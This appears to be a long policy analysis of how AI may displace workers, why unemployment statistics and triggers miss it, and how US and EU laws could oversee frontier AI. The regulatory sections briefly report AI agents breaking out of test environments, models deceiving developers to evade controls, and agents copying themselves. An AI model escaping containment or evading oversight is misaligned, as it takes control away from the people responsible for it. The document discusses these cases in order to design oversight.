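The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need contact with clients, so it doesn't cover customer service. American employers cut more than 130,000 customer service jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, according to official figures in Kelly Services' *Need to Know Briefing* (2026). A government that watched only the index would have missed one of the occupations where jobs were disappearing fastest.

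### Freelance demand and company data

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early effects, because a client can replace a freelancer by not posting the next job. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The tracking firm Vollna found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32% and translation down 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all postings.

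Postings can also fall because clients move to another platform or go back to a freelancer they know. In a working paper, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, instead tracked 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, much less than Vollna's figures might suggest. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients gave less weight to expertise even where they kept hiring, and employment figures would not show that change.

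Prices can also mislead, because they can fall while total spending rises. 虎嗅网 reports that average income per contract for generative AI and creative work on Upwork fell by 13% in a year while the number of contracts rose by 90%, so total spending on this work grew by about 65%. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study carried out with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from this finding, though it is consistent with the fall in simpler work.

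AI companies can also see what customers use their models for. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published an index of how people use Claude. Such data can reveal a new use within weeks, but they cover only one company's customers and can't show what happened to anyone's job. If an accounting firm starts using Claude to prepare tax returns, it might take on more clients or might not replace the next accountant who leaves. Amodei points out in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments have data that companies lack and could greatly expand their statistics. Payroll records combined with surveys of which employers use AI would be much more informative than either alone.

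### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, gives the most striking estimate so far. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US in June to help workers adapt to AI (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). Its backers include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to the staffing firm Kelly Education.

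Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with actual employment. The trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5% of the expected total. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from workers employers never hired rather than from layoffs.

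They also warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, long before AI agents could do much office work, so something else probably started it.

A trend from years when the working-age population was still growing may overstate how many jobs to expect now. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, noted in March that this growth had stopped (Levanon (2026), in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*). However, a shortage of workers can't be the full explanation, since other employers found 4.4 million.

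Entry-level job postings are better evidence of AI's role. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed across the whole economy. The comparison helps to rule out causes that affected every industry equally. But the industries that use the most AI may also be the ones that overhired during the pandemic. The fall is also modest. If 20% of an industry's postings were entry-level, an 8% fall would reduce the share to 18.4%.

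Other evidence is mixed. BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* reports that Levanon blames weak entry-level hiring on both AI and a growing supply of graduates. Kelly Services cites a survey of 1,500 employers in which, among executives at companies using AI, nearly three times as many were increasing junior hiring as were cutting it. AI has probably caused some of the 1.5 million gap, but nobody can yet say whether its share is a tenth or a half.

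### Why unemployment can stay low

New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 210,500 a week in March 2026. Wolf Street's *The US Labor Market Confounds with its Countercurrents* (2026) notes that the average was lower in only a few weeks between the 1970s and the pandemic. In early 2026, only 1% of unemployed people who had been laid off told Gallup that AI was the main reason they lost their jobs. Neither figure includes people who were never hired.

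A company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. If 100 of its 1,000 staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 5% in the first year. American white-collar employment has fallen by an average of only about 0.6% a year since April 2023, so ordinary turnover could easily account for the decline.

People whom employers don't hire may take other work, stay in education or stop looking, and the unemployment rate doesn't count any of them as unemployed. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) describes a Burning Glass analysis which found that workers without degrees may have their best job market in years. Lower unemployment among these workers can offset higher unemployment among graduates in the national rate. Levanon listed unemployment among young graduates as high in March, even though the overall rate was not.

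The Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard figures on displaced workers leave out people who had held their lost job for less than three years. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that it is surprisingly difficult to determine even who is unemployed, let alone whether AI was the cause.

Productivity data could also help detect automation, since output per hour should rise if AI is replacing workers. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* argues that it is too early to declare a structural break, because the spread of computers and the internet brought productivity growth above 3% a year, while the latest quarterly figure was an annualised 0.8%. Levanon described productivity growth as strong and partly due to AI. One quarter's figure is too noisy to show which view is right.

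A decline in entry-level jobs could do lasting damage even if unemployment stays low. In Senate testimony, Heck described "Gateway" jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer service, from which workers move up to better-paid occupations. Half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are Gateway jobs. AI could reduce both the number of these jobs and how much people learn in the ones that remain. A shortage of experienced staff would then appear years later, when it would be hard to trace to AI.

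### Two existing automatic triggers

An automatic trigger starts a response when a published statistic passes a set level, without a new vote. The best-known candidate is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. If *ū*<sub>t</sub> is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, the rule signals a recession when:

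$$\bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \ldots, \bar{u}_{t-12}) \geq 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The Sahm rule, which uses a rise in unemployment to signal a recession, had a very good record until summer 2024. Unemployment then rose enough to cross the rule's threshold, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, but no recession followed.

Extended unemployment benefits, which are already law, give people who have used up their regular benefits up to 13 more weeks of payments, or 20 in some cases. Each state's programme starts separately, when the state meets either the compulsory test or an optional one it has adopted.

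| Test | Level | Comparison with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment (compulsory) | 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years |
| Insured unemployment (optional) | 6% over 13 weeks | None |
| Total unemployment (optional) | 6.5% over three months | At least 110% of the same period in either of the previous two years |

The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular state unemployment benefits as a share of the jobs covered by unemployment insurance. The insurance covers about 150 million American jobs, so a 5% rate in every state would mean about 7.5 million people claiming benefits at once.

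Both triggers could miss workers displaced through unfilled vacancies. The Sahm rule compares unemployment with its recent levels, so a slow rise also raises the baseline. Unemployment could rise by 0.4 points a year for ten years, or four points in total, without ever triggering the rule. The 1.5 million missing jobs equal about 0.9% of the American labour force. If that many people had become unemployed in one year, the increase would have triggered the rule. Spread over three and a half years, they would add only about a quarter of a point a year to unemployment, even if all of them were looking for work.

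Extended unemployment benefits usually don't reach graduates who have never had a job. These graduates usually have no earnings record and can't claim regular benefits, so they don't raise the insured unemployment rate. Those looking for work do count in the total unemployment rate, but even if that rate triggers extended benefits, the extra weeks go only to people who have used up regular benefits.

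Severe unemployment in one industry could also fail to trigger either rule. HR Dive describes a scenario from the jobs site Indeed in which unemployment in the information sector reaches 21.2% by 2032. That sector employs about 2% of American workers, so this would add less than half a percentage point to the national rate. Unemployment also exceeds 10% in finance and business services, which employ many more people, but the scenario would trigger the Sahm rule only if unemployment across these sectors rose quickly.

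### A trigger based on first jobs

A better trigger would measure employment among people who should be starting their careers. It could compare the share of recent graduates in graduate-level jobs with a fixed average from before 2020, and start a response if the share stayed several percentage points lower for six months. A fixed baseline would catch a slow decline. The measure should also include people who have gone back to university, since Levanon expects more graduates to take further degrees when they can't find junior jobs.

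The monthly household survey reaches few recent graduates, so the figure for them would fluctuate from month to month unless statisticians averaged it over many months, which would delay detection. A larger sample would help, and it would cost very little compared with any income programme. Governments could expand the survey now without waiting for a trigger.

A government can help people who can't find work without first establishing that AI caused the problem. If interest rates turn out to be the main cause, the help still goes to people who need it. Income support can therefore have a simple trigger based on employment. Proof of cause matters much more for a tax on AI companies or a restriction on AI use.

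Reporting duties could provide some evidence on causes. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large employers report jobs they cut because of AI and vacancies they chose not to fill because of it. Current statistics lack the second kind of information. But a company may not know why it didn't hire somebody, and one that fears criticism or a tax can blame the economy. *The First-Rung Problem* (2026) goes further and proposes mandatory "AI Labor Impact Statements" and duties to preserve career ladders. Those duties would be very hard to enforce against employers that simply stopped growing.

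### Matching the response to the scale of displacement

In his June essay, Amodei proposes better measurement first, then incentives to keep people in work, and finally long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He argues that governments should accept some cost and inefficiency because AI's productivity gains would probably offset them. He gives no costs, start dates or trigger levels. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that Anthropic has also presented policies for several economic scenarios, including adjustment assistance for displaced workers, changes to the tax code and a sovereign wealth fund.

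The costs, lead times and triggers below are illustrative.

| Displacement | Main measures | Cost | Lead time | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: hiring slows, but most people find other work | Better statistics, reporting duties, retraining | Low for statistics, and about $1 billion for RAISE US's planned programmes | Months for a survey, years for a new qualification | None for statistics |
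| Fast: millions must change occupation within a few years | Wage insurance, hiring subsidies, public jobs | $22–73 billion a year for wage insurance | A year or more to pass a law and set up payments | A sustained fall in graduate or white-collar employment |
| Extreme: demand for labour falls permanently | Basic income, capital accounts, a public fund | About $3.2 trillion a year for $1,000 a month per adult | Years, and longer for a fund | A sustained fall in the share of national income that workers receive |

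Retraining is popular with nearly everyone but works only for some. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may need a new occupation over the next decade, with a range of six to 16 million. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. RAISE US hopes to raise $1 billion, or about $90 for each of the 11 million, which is enough to test programmes but far less than a national scheme would need. In January 2024, only 55.3% of displaced workers aged 55–64 had new jobs, compared with 74.5% of those aged 25–54.

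Wage insurance pays people part or all of the difference when they take a lower-paid job, which gives them a reason to return to work sooner. If 1.1 million people a year changed occupation, lost an average of $10,000 a year and received the full difference for two years, the programme would cost about $22 billion a year. If all 11 million had to change occupation within three years, it would cost about $73 billion a year. Many would lose less than $10,000, because Ramírez and colleagues expect growing occupations to pay more on average than declining ones.

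Wage insurance and Amodei's proposed tax incentives for keeping staff would not help someone who has never been hired, because that person has no previous salary to insure and no job to keep. A retention incentive might reward a company that stopped hiring juniors but kept its existing staff. Since the evidence so far points to reduced hiring, a subsidy for first jobs would be better targeted, although some of the money would go to employers who would have hired anyway.

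Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, offers an alternative that would reach new workers. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling puts full employment ahead of cash payments and would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Plenty of this work needs doing, and a tight job market gives workers more bargaining power. But a laid-off analyst may not want to become a carer, and governments would need time to train people and set up the jobs.

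Extreme displacement is a different problem because it threatens the tax base needed to fund the response. Taxes on personal income and payrolls raise more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If income moved from workers to the owners of AI companies, revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. A government could pass the new taxes early at a rate of zero and let the rate rise as workers' share of national income fell.

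Giving the public a share of AI income takes the longest to prepare. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need about $80 trillion to give every American adult $1,000 a month, more than the whole US stock market was worth in 2025. The fund could therefore replace wages only if AI made the economy far larger and the government had bought its shares before prices reflected that growth. If the government waited until workers were displaced, it would pay the higher price. A small fund or small capital accounts started now would cost much less, and the public would still own an ordinary investment if AI fell short of expectations.

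### Whether disruption would make a response harder

Preparing early matters more if disruption would damage the institutions that have to respond. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* argues that it would. Human-level AI could displace white-collar workers in every region at once, including many who are wealthy and politically influential. Leicht fears that the turmoil could produce unaffordable social programmes or crackdowns on AI, just when governments have to make careful decisions about superintelligence. Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks visible risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to acting, and that common-sense proposals appeal across the political spectrum.

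The pandemic showed that a legislature can act quickly when a shock hits employment, but the agencies that had to deliver the money were not ready. Congress passed a huge relief law in late March 2020, before US unemployment reached almost 15% in April. The law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and covered people without enough work history to claim normally, the group that today's triggers miss. But old state computer systems delayed many payments for weeks or months, and fraud cost at least $100 billion.

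Governments have responded less well to slower displacement. When Chinese imports replaced American factory jobs in the 2000s, help for displaced workers stayed small. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues later found that the places most exposed to those imports became more politically polarised. Displacement through unfilled vacancies looks more like the loss of those factory jobs than like the pandemic, because there is no single month in which everyone notices it. It also affects young people first, and they vote less than older workers, so pressure on governments to act may build late.

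The pandemic was also easier to agree about, since most people expected it to end and few blamed employers. AI displacement could last, and some companies would profit from it. Leicht's fear is plausible for a long, unequal disruption, though nobody has tested it for AI. Leicht recommends bringing political parties and unions into the discussion before they settle on their positions. Passing an automatic programme now would reduce the risk further, because payments could start without a vote during the crisis. A later Congress could still repeal it, but would have to take money from people already receiving it.

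## Whether governments can act before a milestone arrives

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released in the US House of Representatives in late 2026, would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the draft the strongest of three federal proposals and the delay its biggest problem.

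### What AI could do after 18 months

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026. If it keeps doubling every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be:

$$h(t) = 27 \times 2^{t/d}\ \text{hours}$$

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time *d* is 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon doubles five times in 18 months, reaching about 860 hours, or five months of a person's working time. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. At that rate, the horizon reaches about 160 hours in 18 months, a little under one working month.

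| Delay | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 months | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| 18 months | 860 hours | 160 hours |
| 24 months | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |

These are extrapolations, and either trend could break, but they show that the later a law takes effect, the less its drafters know about the AI it will apply to. After six months, the faster trend gives a horizon less than twice as long as the slower one. After 18 months, it gives one more than five times as long.

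The 18 months would begin only once Congress had passed the law. Congress can draft bills quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Getting a vote takes longer. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress also ends in early January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses and has to be reintroduced.

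If the SAFE AI Act became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, more than a year and a half after Kokotajlo expects AI to match the best human AI researchers. It would probably also be late if the company leaders who expect full automation by 2028 are right. On Kwa's median forecast of 2032, the government would still have at least three years.

### Powers that already exist

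Until Congress acts, governments have to rely on two state laws, the EU's AI Act and a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Source | When it applies | What the government can do | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Collect reports and fine companies that break the law or their own safety frameworks | Yes, but only through planning and reporting duties |
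| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same | Yes, in the same way |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines | Disputed |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Ask six companies to keep their promises | Possibly, through standards for internal controls |

California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal deployment and to regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models. The state therefore gets some information about internal deployment, but it cannot order a company to stop.

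Incident reporting under the state laws has a large gap. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares those laws with an early federal draft. Under the state laws, most kinds of critical safety incident count only if they cause actual harm, such as death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count. OpenAI's July break-out was alarming mainly because of what more capable agents might do next time, and a law that covers incidents only after someone is hurt will miss most warnings of that kind.

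SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so the law may not cover them. A state department must review the definition every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published more than a year after California passed SB 53, describes choices the state still has to make in implementing the law. California may also expand it. The ASSURE Act, introduced in December, would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

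The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The Commission had proposed the AI Act more than five years earlier, in April 2021, and the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

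It is unclear whether the EU's powers cover what a company does before it releases a model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes of AI agents from test environments at the two companies. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing them, and this duty would mean little if it began only at release.

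The dispute matters for automated AI research because a company could use a model to build its successors for months without selling it to anyone. On the lawyers' reading, the Commission could do nothing about the model during that time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does and the companies go to court, a final ruling on the question could take years.

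American executive action has been much faster. On September 29, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies could therefore hire auditors before there is a common standard to audit against.

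Three months from signature to auditors is faster than any legislature has managed, but a company can withdraw. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition complained in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition asked the Senate for mandatory audits and for independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

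In practice the administration has more influence than the Accord gives it. Hashim and colleagues say its current approach in effect requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, but this approval is not based on a published standard. None of the four arrangements clearly allows a government to stop a company from using its own unreleased model for AI research.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

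All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In the table, FRONTIER's emergency orders and start dates come from the version introduced in July, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
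| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A model needs approval before release | The government sets binding standards |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Internal deployment | Emergency orders can suspend it | The approval rule covers release | Tests come before internal use |
| When it starts | The main rules are due within 180 days | Once the regulator can issue approvals | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other parts after 18 months |

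MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, is a licensing system. Licensing puts the regulator in a strong position because the company has to wait for permission. But a developer that kept its best model inside the company would have no release to license. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). These monitors would help if they could report on models that never reach the public.

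The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes how the July version of FRONTIER sorts developers into tiers. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and report catastrophic risks from its models, including risks from internal use. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed organisation to assess it continuously.

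Requiring both revenue and spending leaves a gap. A company that raised $20 billion from investors, sold nothing and devoted all its chips to automating AI research would escape the framework, the audits and the continuous assessment, even though that work should get the closest oversight. Emergency orders could still apply to the company.

SAFE is the only proposal of the three that directly addresses the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources that go into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. With these powers, the federal agency could impose limits like those in California's SB 27 nationwide without another vote in Congress.

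*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, adds civil penalties and describes the emergency authority as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a reversal from the July FRONTIER Act, which would have blocked new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called that act's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws. Leaving state laws in place would also let some limits take effect sooner. SB 27's would start in April 2027, probably long before a federal regulator could hire its first evaluators.

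### Why a regulator takes time to start

CAISI would need some of SAFE's 18 months to recruit people able to test frontier models, place them inside companies and write the standards that models have to meet. Until it had done so, a legal duty to test would have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different federal framework, in which the testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". On CAISI's present budget, that requirement would be weak.

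The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors from scratch. But government testing might also be more exposed to political pressure, which CAISI has already experienced. FRONTIER would use private assessors and have Congress's auditors report every year on whether those assessors were independent of the AI industry.

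A short deadline in a bill does not guarantee a quick start either. The July FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for assessors, and criteria for when a changed model needs new checks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The 180 days would already be running while someone found the staff, offices and money needed to begin the work.

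Much of this could happen before any law passes. CAISI could publish draft standards now and test them with companies that volunteer, and the auditors hired under the Accord could gain experience useful to a later licensing system. If early work reduced the 18 months to 12, the time horizon at the start would be about 270 hours instead of 860 on the faster trend.

### Passing powers before using them

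A legislature can also enact a power that stays dormant until a trigger activates it. SAFE's power to limit capability growth could work this way. Congress would hold the difficult debate once, before an emergency, and CAISI would decide later whether to set any limit. The trigger could be a measurement, such as a doubled rate of progress at two companies, or a formal finding by the regulator.

Someone would have to measure whether the condition that activates a dormant power has been met. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Without such data, a power could stay dormant too long because nobody in government knew the condition had been met.

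The definitions in dormant powers go out of date, so an agency needs to be able to update them. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ training calculations, and lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The regulator may need a lower threshold as training gets more efficient. EU law is more flexible. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations if it is equally capable.

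An agency with this freedom could expand its own authority, so it should have to consult and give reasons, which would take some months. A temporary definition lasting, say, 90 days would cover that period.

### Emergency orders

In 2024, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, already included emergency powers over AI, according to Mowshowitz's review. The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed federal version of these powers so far.

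If a licensed assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and needs only a preliminary finding, though the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

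The 90-day limit is valuable because temporary powers often become permanent. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Requiring new evidence for each renewal is a better check than requiring only a signature.

These orders would do little about automated AI research. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Using AI to double the speed of a company's research would not meet that definition, even if everyone agreed that the next model might be dangerous. Only SAFE's growth limits address that situation, and Hashim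 and colleagues list only the emergency halting orders as available from the start.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written in November after California had also recommended mandatory safety standards, asks whether anyone knows what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who would have the authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Testing deserves more attention than it gets, because suspending a frontier model's internal use means finding every copy, and the model may be running in thousands of research jobs at once, in several data centres and on behalf of other AI agents.

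The regulator could find some of the problems inexpensively through rehearsals. Once a year, it could serve a mock order on each company, choose one internal model and time how long staff take to stop it. Officials would practise too, by deciding from incomplete evidence whether to issue the order and then defending their decision before a retired judge.

### False alarms

Most emergency orders might turn out to be mistakes, even if the tests were good. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator reviews 40 new or changed models a year and that one in 200 poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. The share of flagged models that are really dangerous is:

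$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 39.8 \times 0.05} \approx 8\%$$

The regulator would flag about two models a year, and about 11 out of 12 would be safe.

The cost-loss rule shows when that is tolerable. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September, so an order that stopped all its sales for 45 days would cost it about $8 billion in revenue. With an 8% chance that the danger was real, the order would break even if it prevented a loss of about $97 billion. The botnet Amodei describes, which he thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, would easily exceed that threshold. FRONTIER's minimum of $1 billion in damage would fall far below it, at least in financial terms.

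The estimate leaves out the harm to customers who depend on a model, which may be greater than the harm to the company. It also assumes the most drastic order possible. Suspending only a new model, or only its use in research, would leave existing products running and cost a small fraction of $8 billion. Regulators should therefore have several orders to choose from, so that they can justify a narrow one even when the evidence is weak.

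### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would make it much harder to block a model than FRONTIER would. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from an independent assessor's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the assessor.

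The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called himself "viscerally angry" about the bill, noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

Under FRONTIER, the model stops while the company contests the order, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model running while the government argues that it is dangerous. Waiting for a fair hearing that takes three weeks could be too slow if AI agents have already escaped and are copying themselves. Stopping the model first could let a government punish a company on a pretext, because 45 days without sales could do severe damage before anyone proves the pretext false.

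Anthropic has a particular reason to fear the second case after its dispute with the Department of War. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government will be unable to enforce rules on everyone. He may be right, but the fear is not unreasonable, because an emergency power will be available to every future administration, including ones that the people who created it would never trust with it.

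The rest of the draft makes the high bar harder to defend. Assessors could certify themselves, and Bullock expects they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for the assessors or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If the federal procedure proved too slow, nobody else could step in, and only Congress could change the procedure.

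Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November Amodei supported letting the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities, a position that seems hard to reconcile with the leaked procedure.

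One of FRONTIER's clauses gives companies some of the protection that Anthropic wants. It makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could not skip the hearing by using wartime powers instead. The administration could still claim a different reason for the restriction, such as a problem with a government contract.

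A shorter first order would reduce both dangers. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately for ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge would weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of letting it run. Even an order that halted all of Anthropic's sales would then cost the company less than $2 billion in those ten days. At the same 8% odds, the order would break even if it prevented a loss of about $21 billion.

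## Whether preparation can work without other countries

A country can fund a testing body, patch its software and widen its unemployment insurance without other countries' cooperation. It can also regulate the AI companies in its territory with ordinary legal penalties. Slowing frontier development is harder to do alone, because a rival that keeps going can use the time to catch up.

People who want a slowdown disagree about whether the American lead is long enough to allow one. Lifland, who thinks it is far too short, reads Amodei's November essay as implying that good choices in the United States could make the risks "very small", though Amodei never says this outright.

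### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its normal speed, while China carries on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so it lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. In that time the United States makes progress that would normally take *rL*/(1 − *r*) months. The extra time is the difference:

$$\frac{L}{1-r}-\frac{rL}{1-r}=L$$

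If American developers have an eight-month lead over Chinese developers, stopping completely would use it up in eight months, and running at half speed would use it up in 16. Either option gains eight months of extra time. The gain could be larger, because an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers.

| Estimate | What it measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier | About 8 |
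| AI Futures Project | How far China trails the United States | 4–8 |
| AI Futures Project | Time for China to catch up if the United States stopped | About 12 |
| Scher and colleagues | Time for the nearest Chinese company to catch up if the United States stopped | About 6 |
| IFP, best case | The lead after much tighter controls | Over 24 |

IFP bases its eight-month estimate on historical trends in how far these models have trailed the best American ones. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead in AI research may be longer than their lead in products. The method does produce checkable predictions, such as IFP's forecast that Chinese organisations would have a model to match Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

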